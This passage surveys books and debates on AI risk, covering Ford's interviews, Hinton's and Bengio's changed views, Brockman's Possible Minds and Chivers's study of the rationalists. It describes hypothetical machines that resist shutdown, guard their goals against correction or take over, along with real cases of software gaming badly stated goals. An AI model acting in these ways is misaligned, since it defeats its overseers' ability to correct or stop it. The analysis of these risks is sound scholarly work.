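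Mind Matters was more sceptical, suggesting that when readers hear tales of an AI apocalypse, they should remember how wildly the top experts disagree. But disagreement about dates is equally a reason not to trust anyone who promises that AGI is far away. Mind Matters' *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) made the same complaint about Ford's book and John Brockman's *Possible Minds*, because the predictions across the two books conflicted.

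Raschka, a machine-learning researcher who had received a free copy, admired Ford's well-prepared questions and most enjoyed the interviews with the roboticists. He found it "a bit silly" to worry about AGI turning evil and was more concerned about people using existing AI to invade privacy and fabricate news. He compared asking when AGI would arrive to asking someone in the 18th century, after the discovery of electricity, when the first microprocessor would appear.

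### The speakers who changed their minds

Ford could say in 2018 that the most prominent people raising the alarm were not AI experts, but five years later that was no longer true. In Ford's book, Hinton had ranked nuclear war and an engineered plague well above AI as dangers. He left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and then told Reuters that it had become a bigger threat to humans than climate change (Fortune, 2023). That May, he was the first signatory listed on a 22-word public statement calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war.

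His later statements follow much the same line:

| Date | What Hinton said |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | A 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI causes human extinction within 30 years |
| December 2025 | More worried than before, with a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI takes over |
| October 2026 | Humanity is "toast" unless developers make AI care about people |
| November 2026 | AI could be more intelligent than humans in three to ten years |

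The first of these estimates comes from La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026) and the second from Storyboard18. IBTimes UK's *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (2026) reports the October warning. The Indian newspaper Amar Ujala (2026) reports the last prediction and adds that Hinton endorsed other researchers' estimate of a more than 10 per cent chance that AI destroys humanity within the next decade. Hinton's percentages have changed little, but they now cover a shorter period, and a 10 per cent risk over ten years is about three times as high per year as the same risk over 30.

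He changed his mind largely because AI advanced faster than he had expected. In 2018 he told Ford that a machine might hold a convincing two-hour conversation in 10 to 100 years, and that reasoning would be among the last things neural networks did well. By December 2025, Storyboard18 reported, he was saying that AI had become much better at reasoning and at deceiving people. He had never given Ford an argument that a superintelligence would be safe, so he had little reason to stay calm once he stopped believing it was distant.

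Hinton's remedy is now close to LeCun's. He wants developers to give machines a concern for human welfare, like a mother's for her child, that would last even if the machines rewrote their own programs. LeCun had assumed that training would achieve something like this without great difficulty, but Hinton does not, and nobody has yet shown how to do it reliably. Hinton still denies being a doomer. According to Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale”, Geoffrey Hinton*, he thinks AI could bring a wonderful future, but also that people might have been better off never developing it.

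When Bengio spoke to Ford, he thought long-term risks from AI should not dominate the debate. His views changed at about the same time as Hinton's. In March 2023 he signed an open letter that asked laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months, and in May he signed the same extinction statement as Hinton. He later chaired an international scientific review of AI safety, published in January 2025 and again in February 2026. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit that aims to design AI without goals of its own. Hassabis also signed the May 2023 statement, while continuing to run DeepMind, but LeCun did not sign it.

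These reversals make it harder to accept Ford's claim that the opinions of the people he interviewed deserved significant weight. Two of the three pioneers of deep learning misjudged how quickly their own technique would improve, so knowing how to build neural networks had not enabled them to predict where the networks would lead. Their new views could also be wrong, and Hinton's percentages are personal estimates. But both men now hold the more worrying view after seeing systems that did not exist when Ford interviewed them, even though the change took away some of their pride in their life's work.

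## Possible Minds: twenty-five scientists without a common view

Ford asked everyone he interviewed much the same questions. John Brockman, a literary agent who also runs the science website Edge, instead asked the contributors to *Possible Minds* to respond to *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener told general readers what thinking machines might do to society. Most of the twenty-five essayists were scientists, but Brockman also invited an art historian, a gallery director and three historians of science. Stuart Russell, Rodney Brooks and Judea Pearl appear in both his book and Ford's.

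Brockman had known Wiener's work since 1966, when the composer John Cage gave him a copy of *Cybernetics* at a dinner. The collection grew out of a meeting with some of the contributors at a Connecticut hotel in September 2016. Epstein Exposed's *Deep Thinking* (2025) reproduces a pre-publication manuscript from papers that a US congressional committee released. The manuscript's blurb divides the best-known authors into Russell, Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, who are deeply concerned about AI, and Brooks, Daniel Dennett and Steven Pinker, who "have a very different view". The last three also differ from one another. Pinker is hopeful, Brooks is alarmed by what technology companies already do, and Dennett wants the law to punish people who encourage too much trust in machines.

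### Wiener's two warnings

Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of how animals and machines steer themselves by feedback. A thermostat, for example, compares the room's temperature with a target and turns the heating on or off to close the gap. Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, credits Wiener with explaining purpose through feedback, without appealing to a soul or any special property of brain tissue. Wiener thought societies worked similarly, with laws, customs and the media carrying news of mistakes back to the people who could correct them.

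Wiener wrote that, like a genie, a machine that makes decisions from what it has learned will "in no way be obliged to make such decisions as we should have made". He also warned that machines "helpless by themselves" could still let a small group increase its control over everyone else.

The two warnings call for different precautions. A machine that always did what its owner meant would solve the problem of the genie, but it would make the owner more powerful. Most of the essayists concentrate on one of the warnings, and some think Wiener's book has aged badly. The physicist Lloyd (2019), in *Possible Minds*, called it both "remarkably prescient" and "remarkably wrong".

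### Danger from a superior machine

Russell discusses the genie, making much the same argument he gave Ford. Engineers build machines to achieve whatever objective people supply, an approach Russell (2022) later called the standard model of AI in *If We Succeed*. If the objective is incomplete, he warns, a superintelligent machine's motive to preserve itself in order to achieve it might be "insuperable". Long Now's *The purpose that we put into the machine* records his blunter warning at a seminar for Brockman's book that the purpose must be the one we desire, "otherwise we're toast".

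His remedy, as he told Ford, is a machine that stays unsure what people want and learns it from their behaviour. Two other contributors, Tom Griffiths and Anca Dragan, work on what this would take. Griffiths argues that a machine can infer people's wishes only if it has a good model of how people behave. Suppose a woman sets her alarm for six every night, then turns it off every morning and sleeps on. A machine that treated her actions as a perfect guide to her wishes would conclude at night that she wanted to get up and in the morning that she didn't. To help her, it would need to know that people make plans and fail to keep them.

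George Dyson, a historian of technology, thinks the larger project is hopeless. He proposes a law that any system complicated enough to behave intelligently is too complicated to understand. According to Publishers Weekly's *Possible Minds* (2018), he concludes that "provably 'good' AI is a myth". His law is too sweeping, because engineers can prove limited facts about programs that nobody understands as a whole, such as that a program never writes outside its own memory. But "good" is much harder to define than a property like that, so his doubt is reasonable when applied to Russell's hope of proving that a machine will benefit people.

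Tallinn, a programmer who helped create Skype, makes the most extreme claim in the collection. According to Brockman's summary of his essay in *Possible Minds* (2019), continued progress in AI could set off "a runaway process that will likely kill everyone". Tallinn regards this as an environmental danger, because a superintelligent AI with a much larger footprint than ours might make the planet uninhabitable for living things. For example, people need oxygen, but it corrodes metal, so a machine would have little reason to protect the air.

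The main advantage of this version of the danger over the Terminator is that the machine need not want to rule, though it must already run industry on the scale of a planet. In *Why Technologists Fail to Think of Moderation as a Virtue*, a review for the *Los Angeles Review of Books*, Selinger (2019) wished that Tallinn had engaged more with the steps that could lead to that situation or prevent it. The word "likely" has the same weakness here as in Barrat's book.

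Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute with Tallinn and others to reduce such risks, wants researchers to study what could go wrong so that they can prevent it. He also warns that a perfectly obedient superintelligence could be dangerous, because it would carry out its owner's goals efficiently whatever they were. He compares it to Adolf Eichmann, the Nazi official who organised the transport of Jews to their deaths. If he is right, a complete solution to the value specification problem would not rule out catastrophe.

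### Russell and Pinker, premise by premise

Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, rejects both the fear that machines will rebel and the fear that obedient machines will misunderstand their orders. He thinks the first fear confuses intelligence with motivation. Intelligence is the ability to find new ways to reach a goal, and "being smart is not the same as wanting something". Humans have both the ability to reason and a desire to dominate rivals and hoard resources only because natural selection, a competitive process, produced both, and engineers need not combine them in a machine.

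Pinker calls stories about machines that turn the world into paperclips "self-refuting". He argues that they assume people brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine would be foolish enough to give it control of everything without testing it, and that the machine could work out how to rewire brains but not what its makers meant.

| Step in Russell's argument | Pinker's position |
|---|---|
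| Machines may come to make better decisions than people | "Human-level" means little, because intelligence is a collection of skills that each need their own knowledge |
| A clever machine could have almost any goal | He agrees |
| People will leave something important out of the goal | Engineers design for many conditions and test first, and a clever machine would grasp what they meant |
| A machine has reason to protect itself, because it needs to exist to reach its goal | He discusses a wish to dominate, but not self-protection as a means to something else |
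| People may be unable to stop it | Without human cooperation it would be "an impotent brain in a vat" |

Surprisingly, Pinker's best-known point (second row), that goals are separate from intelligence, is also a premise of Russell's argument. If intelligence brought good goals with it, nobody would need to worry about the purpose they put into a machine.

On the first row, Pinker is right that no machine will know everything, since it must learn about people and objects by dealing with them in real time. But Russell's argument does not require such a machine. One that surpassed people at planning, persuasion and programming could be dangerous even if it were very bad at raising children. Pinker's essay has a gap on the fourth row, because Omohundro's chess robot avoids the off switch without any primate instincts. Researchers have since begun to test whether real systems behave this way.

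Their deepest disagreement is in the third row. Pinker says that choosing the action that best satisfies conflicting goals and interpreting what a speaker intends are intelligence itself. But he also distinguishes intelligence from motivation, and by that distinction understanding an instruction doesn't imply wanting to follow it. He therefore hasn't answered Armstrong's point that a machine could know what people meant and have no motive to comply.

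Pinker could repair the argument by saying that engineers will make following people's intentions the machine's goal. A more intelligent machine would then be safer, because it would misunderstand less. This is a serious reply, and the dispute then becomes whether engineers could tell that they had succeeded. Pinker trusts them to, and points out that death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 per cent from their highs in the first half of the twentieth century, because governments and engineers studied accident statistics and changed their designs.

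This record shows that societies learn from accidents, but only after they happen. Pinker's example of a misunderstood goal is a machine that keeps the water behind a dam at the right level by flooding a town. Suppose such a system makes that mistake on one day in 10,000. A year of trials would have less than a 4 per cent chance of revealing the fault. If 1,000 dams then adopted the system, one of them would flood a town about every ten days. Pinker's safety culture would presumably lead engineers to withdraw the system, but only after the first flood. Russell, however, is worried about a machine that has both a reason and the ability to prevent its own withdrawal.

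So Pinker's view is safer to follow while machines fail in small ways that people can survive and correct. His essay gives good reasons to expect many such failures, since engineers develop technology in stages, but it does not show that this approach would work on a machine able to resist correction. His third reason for calm is also out of date, because he described the AI of the time as limited to problems with well-defined inputs and outputs, and people now ask chatbots about almost anything.

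### Deutsch and the disobedient machine

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist, also rejects the usual story, but for nearly the opposite reason. He thinks a true AGI would be a person, and he is sure that one is possible. In *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, recorded by Walker, he says "I am a computer program". He argues from computational universality, the principle that a general-purpose computer can carry out any computation that another physical system can, given enough time and memory. Since a brain is a physical system, some program must be able to do what it does.

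In his essay for Brockman's collection, Deutsch argues that an AGI could not be obedient. A chess program obeys because its makers have fixed what counts as success. People, he argues, create new explanations by questioning any standard they have received, and an AGI would have to be free to do the same. He thinks engineers who tried to control it with rewards and punishments would either cripple its thinking or produce a slave with every right to rebel. He would give AGIs the same rights as people and raise them as members of an open society. He expects that they would then be dangerous in the same way as people, and for the same reasons.

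This directly challenges Bostrom's paperclip machine, because a mind creative enough to outwit humanity could presumably ask whether paperclips were worth making. But it could ask and still want to make them, just as a father can wonder for years why he favours his own children over strangers and still favour them. The comparison with people is also less comforting than Deutsch suggests. Societies cope with dangerous individuals partly because no individual is much cleverer or faster than the police, which would not be true of a superintelligence, however well its makers had brought it up.

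### Tools and their owners

Dennett, a philosopher at Tufts University, builds his essay on Wiener's phrase "helpless by themselves". In *Will AI Achieve Consciousness?* (Dennett, 2019), an adaptation for *Wired*, he writes that "we're making tools, not colleagues" and that the great danger is failing to see the difference. He thinks AGI is possible in principle but undesirable. AI at the time had no goals of its own, and he wanted to keep it that way.

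Dennett's first worry is that people will become dependent on AI. Most mammals make their own vitamin C, but primates came to live largely on fruit and lost the ability. People who rely on AI for decisions could lose skills in the same way and come to need the help they once chose. They would also trust it too much. ELIZA, a very simple early chatbot, convinced some users that they were having a heart-to-heart conversation, which dismayed its inventor, Joseph Weizenbaum. Dennett calls such humanlike touches false advertising.

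Dennett proposes licences for people who operate powerful AI systems, like those pharmacists and crane operators need. To earn one, a candidate would take a reversed Turing test. In the original, a machine tries to convince a human judge that it is human. Dennett's version tests the judge, who must find the system's gaps and weaknesses to get a licence. Insurers would press the system's makers to search for those faults and reveal them. The scheme suits a hospital with a few trained operators much better than a chatbot that anyone can open on a phone.

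Dennett also gives a reason not to build machines that count as persons. He once challenged his students to specify a robot that could sign a binding contract on its own behalf. The difficulty is finding a penalty for breaking the contract. Like Superman, the robot is too invulnerable to make a credible promise, since prison would hardly bother it and dismantling it would not kill it if somebody had kept a copy of its software.

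Omohundro's argument suggests that this is only half right. A robot with a goal loses something in prison, because it cannot work towards the goal there. The threat of prison could therefore hold it to a contract, but would also give it a reason to resist arrest. Dennett's policy avoids the problem only if the machines have no lasting goals, and companies can make money from machines that do. They now sell AI "agents" that carry out long tasks by themselves, many of them with a friendly manner, so the industry has gone against both parts of his advice.

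Brooks told Ford that he did not fear superintelligence any time soon, but he worries that the present situation is more pernicious than even Wiener's worst fears. Wiener could not have foreseen companies that use the fine print of their terms of use to strip people of their privacy. Brooks recommends following Wiener's moral leadership. Wiener refused money from corporations and the military, and his career suffered for it.

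Danny Hillis, an inventor and computer scientist, goes further and says that nation states and corporations are already superintelligences, with goals that do not always match those of their creators. A talk that Edge published supports the idea with Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle from cybernetics that a controller needs as many possible states as the thing it controls. By that reasoning, no individual can control a large company. This argument is too strong, since a court can dissolve a company without matching its complexity. Hillis's comparison is still useful, because people have centuries of experience with powerful bodies whose aims drift from those of their founders, and have learned to restrain them with audits, elections and competition law.

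Pinker puts great faith in norms and institutions as restraints. He argues that they, rather than technology, explain almost all the differences in freedom between countries and periods. Europeans burned heretics when they still wrote with quills, and Britain jailed Bertrand Russell for his pacifism in the radio era. Pinker writes that democracies have long been able to install cameras in every bar and bedroom, but "lack the will and the means" to enforce such surveillance.

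Selinger thought this sounded "decidedly Pollyannaish". He pointed to software that analyses live video and alerts the authorities to anything it classes as suspicious. This weakens Pinker's case because somebody used to have to watch the screens, and no democracy could afford enough watchers. If AI supplies the means, only a lack of will protects people, whereas Pinker's historical evidence comes from periods when a lack of means protected them too.

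### Children and the rights of machines

Other contributors were more interested in what minds are. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist who studies how children learn, compares AI with four-year-olds. A small child can recognise a new kind of animal after seeing one or two, whereas the AI of 2019 usually needed thousands of labelled pictures. Gopnik thinks programmers could get useful hints from watching children. The comparison was a good corrective to claims that human-level AI had nearly arrived, but it gives no lasting reassurance, because programmers who used those hints would bring human-level AI closer.

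George Church, a Harvard geneticist, wants people to worry less about "us-versus-them" and more about the rights of all sentient beings. He says technology has changed modern people so much that they are already "transhumans" compared with people of the Stone Age. If the line between humans and their tools is already blurred, it is a poor basis for deciding whose interests count. Dennett draws that line firmly and says that tools have no rights and should have no feelings to hurt. The two positions are partly compatible, because Dennett is advising on what to build, and Church's question about rights arises if somebody ignores that advice.

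### The reviews, and the case for no verdict

Reviewers enjoyed the variety. In *Foreign Affairs*, Kenneth Cukier called the book "a fascinating map" of AI's likely future, a line Brockman reprints on his page for the book. Cukier was less happy with the contributors' praise for systems that can explain their decisions, because the most accurate systems are often the hardest to explain and nobody in the book had weighed accuracy against explainability. Publishers Weekly found the book exciting and thought the contributors agreed that the main question was what dangers AI might present. This agreement was loose, since the dangers ranged from the end of life on Earth, for Tallinn, to terms-of-use contracts, for Brooks.

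Kelsey Piper reviewed the collection for *Vox* together with Ford's interviews. Edge's *How will AI change our lives?* (2019) reprints her opening, in which she is "intrigued, fascinated, and alarmed in turn". Mind Matters quotes her observation that the experts agree on which questions are critical but "disagree on almost everything else, even basic definitions". The essays do little to narrow these differences, because the contributors responded to Wiener and seldom to one another. Pinker remarks that several of them amplify Wiener's fears, but he names none of them. He also never mentions Russell's proposal for an uncertain machine, which is meant to fix the fault that Pinker says engineers will avoid.

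Selinger thought Brockman should have made political economy a priority when choosing authors, and he disliked the decision to give the last chapter to Stephen Wolfram, the head of a software company. Wolfram expects that AIs will suggest what people should do and that people will mostly follow the advice because it will be good. Selinger replied that big technology companies would love customers to defer to their algorithms without asking who benefits.

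He also cited the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, who has argued that technology executives imagine a superintelligence that stops at nothing because they run their own companies that way. That may explain why the idea appeals to them, but the idea could still be true. Selinger's criticism of the book itself is fair but somewhat overstated, since Brooks and Hillis write about corporate power, and Tallinn does so briefly. But the book has no contributor who studies markets and regulation for a living and could say which limits on companies have worked.

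Brockman does not take a side, which is probably wise, since a literary agent's opinion on a dispute between Russell and Pinker would carry little weight. The collection also avoids a weakness of single-author books, in which one writer chooses which critics to quote and how to summarise them. Barrat, for example, told his readers that AI researchers were complacent. Pinker's objections appear here in his own words, so readers can look for flaws themselves, although they get little help comparing the arguments.

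Dividing the contributors into worriers and sceptics hides their disagreement over whether machines should defer to people. Russell wants machines that do. Tegmark fears what a perfectly deferential machine would do for a wicked owner, and Deutsch thinks deference would be slavery. Dennett would rather not build anything capable of deferring or rebelling. Engineers who accepted Russell's account of the danger would still have to decide whom a machine should obey, and whether it should be able to refuse.

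## Tom Chivers: an outsider examines the people who worry

In *The AI Does Not Hate You*, the British science journalist Tom Chivers asked whether a sceptical newspaper reader should take the rationalist community's fear of AI seriously. He examined both the argument and the people who make it, and tried to reach a judgement himself, whereas Brockman left readers to decide between Russell and Pinker.

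### A journalist among the rationalists

Chivers had trained in philosophy and written for the *Telegraph* and BuzzFeed. He reviewed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014 without treating it as the plot of a Terminator film, and some rationalists emailed him. In 2016 he interviewed Yudkowsky for an article about AlphaGo's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol. A literary agent then took him to lunch and suggested a book.

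Chivers traces the community to email lists of the late 1990s, where people discussed living forever and copying their minds into computers. Yudkowsky's long series of blog posts later drew many of them together. Chivers met members in London and California, but Scott Alexander, who wrote the popular blog Slate Star Codex, was standoffish. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson notes in his *Book Review* (2019) that Yudkowsky apparently agreed only to answer technical questions by Skype.

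Chivers thought the community's members were wise to be wary of journalists. He knew its founder mostly through the founder's writing. His main guide was Paul Crowley, a friendly member who worked as a cryptography engineer on Google's Android phones, and Chivers depended a good deal on him for access to the others.

### The sorcerer's broom

Whenever Chivers told people what he was writing about, they nodded and mentioned the Terminator. In The Irish Times' *Maybe the Rationalists are right*, he explains that people who worry about AI expect a machine to do exactly what it is told, with terrible results. His book's title comes from Yudkowsky, who wrote that the AI neither hates nor loves you, but that you are made of atoms "which it can use for something else". The standard example of instructions followed too literally is Bostrom's paperclip machine, but Chivers has a more memorable one,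 Mickey Mouse in *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, from Disney's film *Fantasia* (1940).

Mickey enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water, then falls asleep. The broom keeps fetching water after the cauldron is full, flooding the workshop. Mickey chops up the broom with an axe, but the splinters grow into new brooms that fetch water too.

Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), worked through the same story in a talk at Google, published as *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*. He imagines that Mickey has written a program for the broom. The program gives a score of 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty, and it chooses actions by their average score, like the engineered machine in Shanahan's book.

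Even this seemingly modest goal gives the broom a reason to keep adding water. It gets no extra reward for overfilling the cauldron, but it can never be completely certain that the cauldron is full. There may be a slow leak, or "full" may mean slightly above the brim. Another bucket makes success a little more likely, and the program gives the broom no reason to avoid flooding the floor.

Mickey cares about the floor. Soares suggests that Mickey would deduct 10 points for a flooded workshop and a million for a death. Suppose the broom is already 99.9 per cent sure that the cauldron is full, and each further bucket halves the remaining doubt. These probabilities, and the chances of a flood given below, are invented.

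| Extra bucket | Added chance of a flood | Change in the broom's average score | Change in Mickey's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 percentage point | +0.0005 | −0.10 |
| Second | 5 percentage points | +0.00025 | −0.50 |
| Third | 20 percentage points | +0.000125 | −2.00 |

Mickey gave the broom a goal with no stopping rule. Each bucket adds less than the one before but still adds something, so the broom always has a reason to fetch another.

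He could add one by subtracting a hundredth of a point for each bucket. The broom would then stop at once, because the next bucket would add only 0.0005 points. But the penalty would have to apply to everything the broom might do. If barricading the door carried no penalty and made it slightly less likely that somebody would empty the cauldron, the broom would barricade the door. Soares wanted a machine that would not try too hard, and said researchers did not yet know how to specify that formally.

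An off switch is also harder to add than it sounds. Suppose the broom scores 1 for a full cauldron if nobody presses the switch, and 1 for shutting down if somebody does. If shutting down is easier than filling the cauldron, the broom has a reason to frighten Mickey into pressing the switch. If filling the cauldron is easier, it has a reason to keep him away from the switch. Soares considered adjusting the scores so that both outcomes were worth the same on average. The broom would then leave the switch alone, but it would have no reason to keep the switch working and would accept an update that deleted it. Soares concluded that engineers would have to deliberately design a capable machine to allow shutdown, not that shutting one down is impossible.

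Like Muehlhauser's Outcome Pump, the broom is a poor model of software that learned by copying people, who stop when the cauldron is full.

Chivers also gives real examples from a 2018 paper on programs that engineers had developed by a process like evolution. One played noughts and crosses against other programs and made impossible moves billions of squares from the board. It won because its opponents ran out of memory trying to represent a board that large and crashed. Another had to sort lists. It deleted them and returned empty ones, which contain nothing out of order.

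These cases show that software does exploit badly stated goals. They are much weaker support for Chivers's next step, in which a powerful AI asked to cure cancer finds it quicker to wipe out humanity with nuclear weapons. The programmers noticed what the noughts and crosses program was doing and could change how it was scored. Chivers's argument therefore also depends on Armstrong's claim that people could not correct a machine more powerful than they are.

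### Odysseus and the chess computer

Many people hope that a machine clever enough to take over the world would also realise that making paperclips is not worthwhile. Chivers raised this with Crowley in a diner in Mountain View. Their conversation appears in *AI* (Chivers, 2019), the *Church Times* extract from the book.

Crowley asked him to imagine that a superintelligent version of Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, had turned Jupiter into computing hardware. If it began to suspect that something mattered more than chess, it would make sure never to think so again, because it would win fewer games if it stopped valuing chess.

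Chivers uses Odysseus to clarify Omohundro's argument that a machine has reason to guard its goals. Odysseus has himself tied to the mast before his ship passes the Sirens. Chivers gives him 10 points for getting home, 1 for hearing the song and none for running onto the rocks. Blocking his ears would earn 10 points. Listening while free to steer would earn 1 at most, because he would wreck the ship. Listening while tied up would earn 11. Odysseus restrains his future self because the song will change what he wants. Chivers adds that he would resist anyone who offered to make him stop caring about his children and then take them away.

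Peter McCluskey, who had also reviewed Barrat's book, thought the Odysseus analogy worked well for a simple AI but less well for one with complicated, human-like goals. He pointed out that the Sirens might leave Odysseus's goals unchanged and only persuade him, falsely, that the rocks are a good place to be. Similarly, a machine that refused to let people rewrite its goals might still accept evidence that it was pursuing them foolishly.

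Shanahan told Chivers that stable goals are mostly what people should want. A machine that gave up curing cancer after three days and became fascinated by birds would be useless. He thought engineers could probably make a reward function stable. Holden Karnofsky, whose organization Open Philanthropy funds AI safety research, saw a danger in stable goals. If a superintelligence built in 1800 had preserved the values of 1800 forever, slavery might still be legal. Stability therefore helps only if the goals are right at the start or people can still correct them.

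### Beliefs as probabilities

Chivers's second subject is how rationalists try to think. They treat a belief as a probability that should change with the evidence. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that the rationalists are right to fear AI. She then learns something three times as likely to be true if they are right as if they are wrong. Her odds rise from 2 to 98 to 6 to 98, a probability of just under 6 per cent. She should change her opinion considerably but still think they are probably wrong.

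Rationalists also study biases, which are systematic errors in human judgement. Chivers's example is people who avoid city centres for fear of terrorists but drive to work without worrying. He spends seven chapters on biases and ends with what he calls the most important one, which is that knowing about biases can make people more biased, because they can then find an error in every argument they dislike.

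McCluskey thought Chivers glossed over this problem, since readers who have just learned about biases can hardly fix it by learning more about them. The problem also applies to the rationalists, as it did to Muehlhauser's lessons in reasoning. They can attribute a sceptic's doubts to a reluctance to think about strange ideas, and the sceptic can reply that clever people are especially good at defending a frightening story they already believe.

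### Cult, doomsday movement or neither

Critics call the rationalists a cult, or a millenarian movement, meaning one that expects the present world to end suddenly in disaster or paradise. The resemblance is obvious, since many of them, in Chivers's account, expect superintelligence to kill his children or make them immortal. They also have a revered founder, a large body of writing and unusual domestic arrangements. Many are polyamorous, having several partners with everyone's consent, and one sceptic Chivers quotes calls the community a "sex cult".

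Chivers takes seriously the charge that they are a cult, but rejects it. He also argues that psychoanalysing people can't show whether their beliefs are true. He is right, since people's reasons for fearing a danger don't change whether it is real. But how a group forms its beliefs does affect how strong its agreement is as evidence, as it did for Barrat and the MIRI authors.

Aaronson offers some evidence against the charge that the rationalists are a cult. He reports that they relish challenges that would be fatal to their worldview, whereas a cult would shut the questioner out. He also calls Scott Alexander, with his constant doubts and changes of mind, perhaps the "least culty cult leader in human history". Aaronson is friendly with the community, although he had earlier found parts of it cultish.

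Chivers describes another problem caused by the same openness. Rationalist forums let misogynists and white nationalists, whom other sites would have banned, argue their case politely. This attracted more of them and hurt the community's reputation. Chivers gives feminism and the far right a short chapter each, and his defence is close to the one Alexander would give.

Later events make his reassurance look incomplete. The Spectator's *The end is nigh*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, mentions accusations that an "extremist rationalist cult" around an activist known as Ziz led to several murders and suicides in the United States. The case suggests that people who follow arguments wherever they lead, and expect the end of the world, can become dangerous without a central leader telling them to, though one violent group does not make the whole community a cult.

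### "I don't expect your children to die of old age"

Crowley told Chivers this, and the remark stayed with him. Crowley meant that superintelligence would arrive within the children's lifetimes and either destroy them or free them from ageing. The Church Times' *Mind of its own* (2019) reports that Chivers was in tears during his research. He had followed each step of the argument for months and found it hard to reject, but he could not fully believe it.

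Chivers took the conflict to the head of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a community organization that teaches reasoning skills. According to a *TLS* review of *The Rationalist's Guide to the Galaxy*, reprinted by Hachette, he told her, "I'm scared for my children". She led him through an exercise called internal double crux, in which a person argues for each of two conflicting attitudes as if they belonged to two people, then looks for the claim on which they differ. Chivers warned readers that this would sound "a bit mystical and self-helpy", but insisted that it wasn't.

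McCluskey called Chivers's account of the exercise a great description of perhaps 3 per cent of what CFAR teaches. He was surprised that Chivers did not connect it with his chapters on bias, because the exercise is one answer to the problem those chapters leave unresolved. It makes people test their own reactions instead of looking for faults in other people's.

Because the exercise shows only what someone believes, Chivers relied on numbers to judge whether the belief was right. In The Irish Times, he cited surveys in which AI researchers put the chance of an existential catastrophe, which he explains as everyone being dead, at about 15 to 20 per cent on average. If they had overestimated the risk tenfold, it would still be 1 or 2 per cent in his children's lifetime. He already worried a great deal about his children dying in a road accident, a risk he put at about 0.5 per cent.

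On these figures, the researchers could have overstated the danger of AI by a factor of 30 and it would still match that of the roads. But Chivers had no particular reason to assume they were off by a factor of ten rather than a hundred. The road figure comes from counting deaths, while there is no record of past AI catastrophes to check the researchers' guesses against. Chivers's comparison shows that a parent can reasonably worry about AI without thinking disaster probable, but it does not establish how large the risk is.

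Chivers concludes, in a passage that the blog Marginal Revolution quotes, that AI is not "definitely going to destroy humanity" but that the danger is likely enough that people cannot ignore it. He sees a "small but non-negligible probability" that people will one day think Yudkowsky, Bostrom and their readers saved the world. That claim is about the rationalists' influence as well as the danger, because for them to have saved the world, the threat must have been real and their warnings must have made the difference. If the threat had a 10 per cent chance of being real, and the warnings then had a 20 per cent chance of making the difference, the chance of both would be 2 per cent.

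### Did he like them too much?

Aaronson called the book "a triumph". He knew of almost no other outsider who had assessed the rationalists' ideas "on a scale from true to false, rather than from quirky to offensive". He predicted the main objection would be that Chivers understands the rationalists so well and agrees with them so often that he must secretly be one of them. Aaronson answered that Chivers keeps challenging the people he meets.

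Aaronson is not neutral about the book, because Chivers defends him in it over a blog comment about feminism that had brought him a great deal of abuse. Aaronson says the episode taught him who his friends were. Wood (2019), in *Superintelligence, Rationality, and the Race to Save the World*, judged the book "friendly, fair-minded, and (occasionally) critical", but he already shared the community's worry and quoted Yudkowsky in his own talks. McCluskey, mostly an insider since 2012, wrote that he would like Chivers and Yudkowsky to write a book together and that this one was a close substitute, which he meant as praise but a sceptic could cite as a criticism.

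Steven Poole was less charmed in his *Spectator* review, *Could AI enslave humanity before it destroys it entirely?* (2019). He called the book "pleasantly journalistic if rather dishevelled" and preferred Russell's *Human Compatible*, which he found more orderly. He thought AI was overhyped again, with hidden human workers doing much of what companies credited to machines. But he conceded that even a cult might be right about the danger, and that people should take it as seriously as a large asteroid strike, which is unlikely but could end the human race. Poole had no affection for the rationalists but reached nearly the same verdict as Chivers, so it does not depend on liking them.

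Chivers's sympathy for the rationalists may have affected what he left out. McCluskey noticed that Chivers gives only vague hints about why other AIs couldn't stop one bad AI, and had raised the same point about Barrat's book. The rationalists' case depends on other AIs being unable to stop it, so a more hostile interviewer would probably have pressed them to explain why.

McCluskey also objected to Karnofsky's proposal, reported by Chivers, that governments and companies sign treaties agreeing to submit AGI designs to outside inspection before switching them on. Chivers mentions that companies might lie, but McCluskey thought the larger problem was the number of designs. Developers might switch on a promising new version every day, and inspectors could not examine them all. A workable treaty would have to identify the few design choices that matter, and he saw little sign that experts agreed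 on those.

In an early description, Chivers's literary agency promised a trip into "a very strange and occasionally sinister internet subculture". The finished book is much kinder. The agency was trying to sell the book, so its description is poor evidence of what Chivers thought beforehand. But if he did expect something sinister, what he found could have changed his mind as easily as the friends he made. He seems to have gone easier on the community than on its argument, since he would not accept its more confident predictions even from Crowley, whose judgement he admired.

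### After the book

Chivers still held this middle position in an interview after publication. He called dangerous superintelligence plausible and compared it with YouTube's recommendation software, which was designed to hold people's attention and did so partly by steering some of them towards conspiracy theories, an effect YouTube had not intended. But he gave his own money to charities that fight malaria and parasitic worms, because he thought his donation would make a difference there but not at a large research institute.

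Chivers also sometimes wondered whether the case for AI safety worked like a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to return it tomorrow with a trillion times as much money inside. If the promised sum is large enough, handing over the wallet looks like a good bet on average, even though the stranger is almost certainly lying. In the case for AI safety, an enormous number of future lives takes the place of the money. By his own figures the comparison fails, because a 1 per cent risk is far larger than the chance that a mugger will keep such a promise.

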